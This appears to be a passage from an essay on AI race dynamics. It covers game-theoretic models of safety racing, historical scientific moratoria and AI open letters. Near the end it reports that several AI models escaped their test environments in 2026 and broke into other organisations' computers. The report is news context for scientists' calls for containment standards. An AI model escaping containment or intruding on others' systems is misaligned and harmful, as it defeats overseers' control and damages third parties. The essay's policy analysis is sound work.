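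*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies promises of this kind with penalties. In its model, two teams work through a series of steps towards a large prize. An unsafe team saves the cost of precautions and moves *s* times as fast as a safe one, but it risks a disaster that destroys its own gains. Over time, teams copy the strategies of more successful teams.

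Without promises or penalties, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster and on *s*, how many times as fast unsafe teams move as safe ones. When the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), teams become safe on their own. When it is below 1 − 1/*s*, speed is worth the risk for the teams as a group. Between these values, the teams would do better if all were safe, but they end up working unsafely. If unsafe teams move one and a half times as fast, this happens when the chance is between 33 and 78 per cent.

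Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other to be safe. If a team breaks its promise, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down, but a partner that does this also slows itself. In the lower part of the conflict range, the strategy that spreads most is to make the promise, keep it if the partner also promises, race if the partner refuses, and punish any partner that cheats. When punishing slows the punisher almost as much as the cheat, some teams make the promise and race anyway.

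A penalty on every unsafe team would also discourage risks that were worth taking. With optional promises, teams that want to take such risks can decline to promise and race openly. In the model, only the decision to join is voluntary, and a team that joins and cheats is penalized. The voluntary White House accord sets no penalties, so the model doesn't support commitments of that kind. Han and colleagues also count only the teams' gains and losses, and in their model a disaster never hurts the other team or the public. Including those harms would shrink the range in which racing is "worth it."

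Some evidence suggests that people's restraint depends on what others do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which replaced the human players with language models, describes the rules of the game. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices raise the chance that the company loses everything it has earned. A game with modest stakes is a weak guide to how a board of directors would behave. But if real developers behave in the same way, the company that is behind is the greatest risk to an agreement, and a freeze that holds everyone in their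 current position gives that company the least reason to sign.

### When coming second is not a disaster

The case for racing is strongest if the first developer to reach some goal takes everything. Askell and colleagues doubt that the first developer always does. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, which often outweighs the advantages of being first. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line.

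*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries in which the winner's advantage, *W*, can vary. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely. If *W* is close to 0, losing safely is almost as good as winning, so neither country has much reason to accept extra danger. *W* has the same effect as enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tested a less extreme prize in a model of three AI laboratories. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

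| Conditions in the model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories race, but speed matters half as much for winning | 29 months | 49% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets a common pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and 75 per cent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. He also set the importance of speed in his model so that the laboratories would race at the assumed pace, so the model can't show why real companies race. The rest of the table is more useful because it shows that a prize well short of everything can still support a dangerous race, and that the race is much slower when the prize depends less on speed.

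Each laboratory in the model speeds up because it wants the prize for speed and ignores the danger to its rivals. If Gan removes the prize first, he closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates, removing the prize then closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The effects of the two reasons multiply, so neither percentage measures the importance of the prize by itself.

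A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only partly, if at all. A pledge by all three laboratories to follow the common pace wouldn't hold, since each would gain by speeding up again. Audits are only a partial substitute for a common rule. In Gan's model, when the laboratories must spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, they race even faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. He therefore expects the White House accord, which provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, not to slow the race.

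In Gan's model, publishing every finding immediately would work as well as a common rule, because no laboratory could get ahead and none would have a reason to hurry. He notes that in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Developers who fear the accident

In the model by Han and colleagues, a disaster harms only the team that caused it. But a large enough accident would probably harm a developer's employees and owners, whoever caused it. To see how much this matters, suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with *a* = 10, *b* = 12, *c* = 4 and *d* = 0, each developer that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would lower both developers' payoffs by 30.

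Racing alone now lowers the racer's payoff by 3 on average, so *b* falls to 9. If both race, each loses 6, so *c* falls to −2. A developer that holds back while its rival races can still be harmed by an accident the rival causes, so *d* falls to −3. Since *a* is now greater than *b*, the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. A developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same.

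If each racer adds less than about 7 percentage points to the risk of an accident, *b* stays above *a* and the prisoner's dilemma returns. A developer that puts the added risk at 10 points would hold back with a like-minded rival, but it can't expect restraint from one that puts it at 2. If it knows the rival's estimate, it will race too. Disagreement about the risk can break an agreement even when everyone is honest and fears the same accident. Each racer also ignores the loss of 3 that it imposes on its rival. With ten developers, it would ignore nine times that loss.

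Some developers may also think they are more careful than their rivals, conclude that the world is safer if they win, and race because they fear an accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a "Saviour's Trap" in which players have different beliefs of this kind. It suggests that the trap can also arise when rational players invest different amounts in safety research.

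*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit, where a disaster would end the profits of both. Each firm can change how fast it develops AI at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe improves at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and the danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

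Whether the firms can sustain a shared safe pace depends on the rate of disaster that a race would bring. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they can't, and they race. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a safe pace is stable, but a race in which both always go at top speed is not. Between these limits, either outcome is possible. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, both firms would prefer the safe pace. But against a rival that always races, a leader gets 0.340 if it slows down and 0.345 if it races, so it races too. As in the assurance game, the firms could get stuck in a race that neither wants.

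Fudenberg and Koh also show that the firms can use the threat of a permanent race to keep each other to the safe pace. The threat weakens if firms keep new models private before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range of danger, a long enough delay makes the safe pace impossible to sustain. Information helps here because the firms can respond to what they learn, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it did harm. Verification is therefore most useful when it comes early enough for rivals to act on it.

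Restraint may become harder to keep as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop developing frontier AI while their computing power keeps growing. With more computing power, a secret project could pass the point where both sides stopped in less time, so the other side has less time to catch it and needs closer monitoring to deter it. The pause can last only while that monitoring costs no more than each country gains from cooperating, which in Gan's example is true through month 18.9.

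## What earlier scientific moratoria achieved

The models of rivalry assume that a developer can hold back if it wants to. Some people think this makes little difference in the end, because somebody will build whatever can be built. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, stated a careful version of this idea, the *technological completion conjecture*. He suggested that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If funders neglected one line of work, the capability would only arrive later, either by another route or because better instruments and general knowledge had made the neglected route very easy.

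Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. A physically possible capability might be too hard to reach with any amount of work, or people might go on doing research indefinitely and never develop a technology they could have developed. He also distinguishes having a capability from using it, so someone who accepts the conjecture can still favour differential technological development.

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She lists valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Progress can also stall when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that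 a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, gives a longer list of cases. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb was never built. Maas thinks people overlook such cases because histories barely mention unbuilt weapons, and because people assume afterwards that the weapons would never have worked.

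The two lists count against the belief that a valuable technology arrives at about the same time whatever anyone decides. They don't refute Bostrom's conjecture, which is about the long run and allows for centuries of delay. Governments made many of the decisions in the lists, sometimes because of cost or infighting. The lists also leave out technologies that people tried and failed to stop, so they don't give a success rate. Six episodes are more relevant to whether researchers can restrain themselves, because in each one scientists proposed or accepted the limit.

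### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if a splitting atom released enough new neutrons, each split could cause more, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, and raised the idea of keeping such results out of the journals so that Germany wouldn't learn of them.

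Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working at Columbia University, found the extra neutrons in March and held back their papers. Physicists in Britain were willing to do the same. Joliot-Curie's group, which had already published a first result, refused in April. It replied that the proposal came too late because the American press had reported related work in February. Its members also wanted to be first and disliked secrecy in science. The Americans then published too. On 22 April the French group reported in *Nature* that each split released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is nearer 2.5). Two days later, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives.

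Few moratoria could have better coverage, since only a handful of laboratories were doing this work and most of them were willing to take part. The French group's refusal was still enough to defeat the moratorium. The group lost nothing by refusing and got the credit for the result.

A second attempt, in 1940, went better. With the war under way, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the editors of American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to postpone the sensitive ones. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors kept their claim to have been first. Grace suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which a journal would check a result, announce only that it exists and record who had it first. Among other things, the physicists withheld Fermi's finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons. German physicists measured graphite's absorption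 incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which was scarce, although historians disagree about how much that delayed them.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared, and he correctly warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. By then the US government had taken over the research, and many of the physicists who had withheld their papers were helping to build the weapon. They had never meant their restraint to stop the work.

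*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) explains why writers on AI return to this period. Scientists at the time could see that a bomb was possible before anyone had built one, and some AI researchers think they are in the same position.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut out a piece of DNA, join it to DNA from another organism and copy the result in bacteria. Some worried about making a new disease by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique and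 were best placed to pursue this work, both signed.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should follow the halt. The biologists replaced it with graded precautions. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier ones needed special rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They agreed to keep postponing a few experiments. AI researchers drew up their own principles at the same centre in 2017.

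In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, turned the precautions into guidelines. An institution that took NIH money had to follow them or risk losing it.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) repeats a common claim that the moratorium "has been universally observed". As far as anyone knows, that is true of the seven months between the letter and the meeting. Compliance with the guidelines was more mixed. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was trying to copy the insulin gene used a carrier molecule before the NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the material, and the news came out in *Science* some months later. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, put altered DNA into two patients abroad without the approval he needed. He lost federal grants and his position as head of his division.

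Companies could choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines. Genentech, which Boyer helped found in 1976, built its insulin gene chemically, a method that the guidelines restricted less, and announced in 1978 that it had used bacteria to make human insulin. The NIH began to relax the guidelines at about the same time, as experiments failed to produce the feared diseases. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed no special permission.

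Critics think admirers overstate the biologists' sacrifice. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites accounts in which self-interest was more evident at Asilomar than altruism. By these accounts, the scientists would have invited strict outside regulation if they had given up nothing, and by treating the problem as a technical one, they made themselves the only people qualified to discuss it. The biologists did keep control of their field, but they also postponed experiments that some of them badly wanted to do.

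### Cryptography around 1980

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, and academic interest grew quickly. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, worried that the new research would give other countries codes the agency couldn't break.

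In July 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its members might break arms-export law by presenting papers on cryptography. On legal advice, Hellman presented two students' work himself so that they wouldn't bear the risk. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist, but withdrew it after protests.

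Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then asked for talks. In 1981 a study group made up mostly of academics proposed that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The others had reason to fear that Congress might pass something stricter, as the biologists at Asilomar had also feared.

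The review scheme didn't cover cryptographers in other countries, or Americans who chose not to take part. Anyone could see when an author ignored the NSA's advice, because the paper appeared in print, but the NSA couldn't penalize the author. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, but the activist John Gilmore got a copy and posted it online. The scheme faded as the field grew and companies found uses for encryption.

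*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares cryptography with AI. Both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware and have a very wide range of legitimate uses, so similar controls might suit both. If so, the voluntary review is a discouraging precedent, because it required very little of researchers and still didn't last.

### Bird flu, 2012–2017

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin separately altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause for 60 days any experiments that might make the virus spread more easily among mammals. They extended the pause and ended it after a year.

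The signatories came from most of the leading laboratories in the field, and nobody has reported a breach. But the pause delayed only new experiments. In mid-2012 both groups published the experiments they had already finished, and in August 2013 Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced plans for similar work on another bird flu virus, H7N9.

The researchers could punish a defector only with disapproval, but the US government could withhold funding, because it helped to fund both groups. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and H5N1 at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It later exempted some projects, and lifted the pause in December 2017 once it had a procedure for reviewing each proposal. Within about a year it had approved new work by both groups.

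The government has since reversed itself. *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that a July 2026 policy replaces the earlier frameworks. Wain-Hobson, a critic of gain-of-function research, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and reads it as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

The United States Government's (2026) rules rely on its position as a funder. Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal meets the definition of dangerous work, and independent reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. A researcher who finds that a project may have become dangerous must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such work can lose its federal money and be barred from federal life-science funding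 for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also report any privately funded dangerous work every year, but the government acknowledges that stopping all such work would take new legislation.

### Heritable genome editing, 2015–2019

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made gene editing cheap and fairly easy after 2012. If doctors edit an embryo, the child can pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to start a pregnancy until it was safe and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. They did not call for limits on laboratory research. The statement had authority because national academies from the United States, Britain and China had convened the summit, but no laboratory or clinic had to sign anything.

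In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Shortly before, a journalist had found his plans in a clinical trial register. Several foreign scientists had known something of the project but raised no public alarm. He wanted publicity and had prepared videos to present his work. If he had preferred secrecy, the twins might have grown up without outsiders learning of the experiment.

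He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited human embryo. Scientists had condemned him almost unanimously, but the serious penalties came from his employer and the state.

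Nobody has credibly reported another birth since the third child from the same project. The limit has held fairly well, with one known breach, but the pressure on it is growing. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were openly working towards heritable editing, while professional bodies for gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. This resembles the process Bostrom describes, in which general progress makes a neglected capability easy enough for a small group to reach.

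### Mirror-image bacteria, since 2024

Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of most of them. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, so immune systems and the viruses that normally attack bacteria might fail to recognise it. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the warning concerned bacteria able to replicate and sustain themselves. Mirror molecules on their own are often useful. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-form amino acid.

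The authors concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of them had once hoped to create such bacteria, according to the announcement by JCVI, an American genomics institute. Immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, a co-author, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

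Much of the response so far has come from funders. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have confirmed that they won't pay for research to create mirror life. The US rules of July 2026 classify this research as dangerous and bar federal agencies from funding it. UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a global moratorium, and a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General wants a global forum on governance. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, describes a joint statement by an American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation that mirror organisms should never exist. In September 2026 scientists met in Singapore to work on recommendations.

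No laboratory seems to be ignoring the warning against mirror life. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reports that no group is known to be working on mirror organisms, although the EU, the United States and China funded projects, some as recently as 2019. This is encouraging, but it is an easy test of self-restraint because experts think the technical problems will take another 10 to 30 years to solve. *Biological risk from the mirror world* also describes a small subfield with little money, many of whose researchers signed the warning.

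The harder problem is where to put the limit. Some scientists want to build mirror versions of ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, because they could simplify the manufacture of mirror drugs. Others think this goes too far towards a living mirror cell, which would need ribosomes. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of a later warning whose company works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that regulators shouldn't draw the line "just before the final bad outcome". Even a small breach of such a limit could be disastrous. But an earlier limit would forbid more useful work, so more people would have reason to oppose it.

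Some scientists also doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Researchers cannot settle the matter by making the bacterium, so they have to test parts of the argument, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules.

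Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct, with voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, that could prepare the way for government action. The Straits Times points out that there is no binding global ban and that many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that AI more powerful than today's could considerably shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium. If he is right, researchers now outside the field could enter it before the rules are ready.

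### What the lasting cases have in common

None of the six moratoria had entirely favourable conditions. The table compares them with an agreement to limit the training of the most capable AI models.

| Limit | Who could do the work | Common funder | Reward for carrying on | How others would notice a breach | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy on fission | A handful of groups | None in 1939 | Scientific credit, then a weapon | Publication | Weeks in 1939; from 1940 until the government took over |
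| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories, then many more | NIH, in the United States | Small, then large | Papers and colleagues | Seven months, then binding guidelines |
| Review of cryptography papers | Any able mathematician | Only in part | Credit, then commercial use | Publication | Faded within about a decade |
| Bird flu experiments | A few secure laboratories | Largely the US government | Credit and grants | Papers and grant reports | One year by choice, then 38 months without new funding |
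| Heritable genome editing | Many clinics and laboratories | None | Fame, perhaps later profit | Often only if someone talks | Since 2015, with one known breach |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Several | Almost none | Papers and grant reports | Since 2024 |
| Training frontier AI | A few companies | None | Very large | Release of a model, but not its training | No common limit yet |

Having few laboratories helped, but it wasn't enough in 1939, because one group of physicists wanted to publish and nobody could stop it. A common funder mattered more. The NIH could keep the recombinant DNA precautions in force after enthusiasm for them had faded, and the US government paused bird flu work for three times as long as the researchers had. Where there was no common funder, restraint lasted best when people had little to gain by breaking it. In most cases, researchers also gave up only a narrow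 part of their field.

Pretraining resembles bird flu research more than cryptography because so few companies can carry out the largest training runs, but the search for cheaper training methods is much closer to cryptography. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit some such research, and it cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept such prohibitions. Asilomar is weak support for such a broad ban, because the biologists gave up two kinds of experiment for seven months, while many AI researchers would have to give up their main line of work for much longer.

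No funder can do what the NIH did, because the largest AI companies pay for their research with their own revenue and investors' money. The rewards are also far larger than in any of the six cases. Maas observes in a Verfassungsblog essay that people found it easier to abandon technologies that took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses during development. But AI companies can sell each model while they build the next.

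A breach would also be hard to detect. Joliot-Curie and He Jiankui revealed what they had done because they wanted the credit, but a company that trained a model beyond an agreed limit would have strong reason to keep it secret.

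## Open letters, pledges and principles

In 1974, biologists halted some of their experiments with a letter signed by the people best placed to do them. AI researchers have published many letters since 2017, but most signatories were asking others to stop or act. None of the letters has led to a collective halt.

A letter can't penalise those who ignore it, but it can show that many people hold a view, protect those who fear speaking alone, and ask someone with power to act. Suppose ten engineers at a company all worry about a project, but each will object only if at least three colleagues do too. All ten stay silent, and each may conclude that the other nine are content. If an organiser collects their names privately and publishes them together, all ten can object at once. The worry is then *common knowledge*, meaning that each engineer has it, knows that the others have it, and knows that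 the others know this too. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gave creating common knowledge as one purpose of its 2023 statement on AI risk, which said in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Rival companies can also learn something about each other from signatures. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose it puts the likelihood at 60 per cent, and the rival then signs a statement in favour of restraint. If a rival that meant to hold back would sign with probability 0.9, and one that meant to race with probability 0.45, the estimate rises to 75 per cent and the developer holds back. If both kinds of rival were equally likely to sign, the estimate would stay at 60 per cent and the developer would race.

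A company that signs and then races looks hypocritical, so a company that plans to race has some reason not to sign. That reason is weak when the statement is vague. Vague statements therefore tend to attract more signatures, but each signature is weaker evidence of what the signatory will do.

### Principles and a weapons pledge

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs and scholars to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The meeting led to the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that has since collected 5,720 signatures. One principle asks teams to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another asks for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. Neither specifies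 the standards, who should check them, or what a team should do if a rival ignores them.

According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leaders of AI laboratories agreed to the Asilomar AI Principles, as did some researchers who doubt that AI threatens human survival, including Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. The principles asked for little, which probably made it easier to agree. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that the public would have to trust technology elites to follow the principles and interpret them reasonably.

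*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical study in the *Journal of Digital Social Research*, credits the principles with setting the agenda for later lists of AI principles. California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the original principles in 2018. But they contained no instruction for any researcher to give up a particular piece of work.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) called on governments to pass laws against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Until such laws existed, signatories promised not to help develop, make, trade or use these weapons. When the institute announced the pledge in July 2018, more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed, including Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk (Future of Life Institute, 2018).

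This was a clearer limit than anything in the principles, but it covered only those who chose to sign. A government that wanted such weapons could hire other engineers. Nobody had the job of checking on signatories, and anyone who broke the promise risked only embarrassment. Many signatories had probably never planned to build weapons, so the promise required little change from them. At a New York forum in September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin negotiating a binding treaty.

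### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute tried something closer to the biologists' moratorium. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't agree on a pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance.

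The letter therefore dealt with coverage and verification, and left any penalty to governments. Its limit was less clear, because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a substitute measure. The institute also said it believed the companies would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. In other words, it thought they were in an assurance game.

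The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but almost none from people who could have ordered a pause. Musk was the only leader of an AI company among the prominent supporters, and that July he announced a new AI company, xAI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The institute's staff had written it with advice from a few experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Pranksters added false names after the text leaked early.

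No company paused, and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) instead lists hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT had by then also made AI a political issue. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained that there had been plenty of talk but no new laws. The institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, said that leaders needed to be able to steer and halt AI development, and that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now".

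### Asking governments for brakes

In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. More than 1,000 people had signed when The Decoder reported on it, and the total has since passed 134,000. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* describes an unusual mixture of supporters, including Prince Harry and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon.

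Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a "proposal to require adequate safety measures" rather than a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. The text doesn't specify when a developer would have to stop or who should impose the prohibition, although only governments could. Developers can't predict which abilities a model will gain during pretraining, so a company could build a prohibited system without meaning to. According to the overview of open letters, no leader of an AI company had signed by the end of that month.

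Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023, which named extinction as a risk but proposed no restriction. In September 2025 more than 200 people asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed and their chief executives did not, even though the statement left the choice of lines to governments.

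In July 2026 employees of the frontier developers published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,386 by a later count on its website. They included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Nearly a quarter of the launch signatories, 267 people, withheld their names. Many employees evidently felt safer if their employers couldn't identify them, even with such senior people on the list.

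The signatories feared that automated AI research could make AI advance faster than people could understand or control it. They said nobody had slowed down because every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that this would work only if countries did it together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

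In 2023 the institute appealed first to the laboratories and treated governments as a last resort, whereas the employees went first to a government. They asked for the means to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so. This fits their own diagnosis, because a company that would lose by slowing down alone needs a way to bind its rivals. But the statement did not commit the signatories to any action in the meantime, although some of them help decide how fast their companies move. They could have promised to slow down if named rivals did the same. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, came closest, writing that he would like laboratories to begin designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. He had signed partly to help establish common knowledge that such mechanisms might be necessary. Some of the companies have since proposed limits of their own,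 and Amodei has argued for a slower pace in his essays.

Nearly all the signatories at launch worked for four American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic. The statement is good evidence of opinion inside those companies, but it does little to reassure them that Chinese developers, whose restraint they would also need, would hold back.

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower request. Several AI models had escaped from their test environments that year and broken into other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report, the scientists proposed an international body that would set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious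 incidents, which it would eventually make public. In the meantime, they said, organisations that build or test such models should adopt strict containment immediately and at first keep the models disconnected from outside networks.

In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Riehl (2026) quotes David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, as saying that the group consulted people in both AI and computer security. The registry would provide a form of verification, which most of the earlier statements lacked, but it would depend on developers reporting their own failures unless the regulator could inspect them. The scientists thought that voluntary commitments were not enough, but an international regulator can punish a company only if governments give it that power.

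Scientists had made a similar appeal for an international body in September 2024, when the danger was easier to dismiss as hypothetical (Fortune, 2024). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board" shortly before the October 2026 letter. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

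### Reasons for not signing

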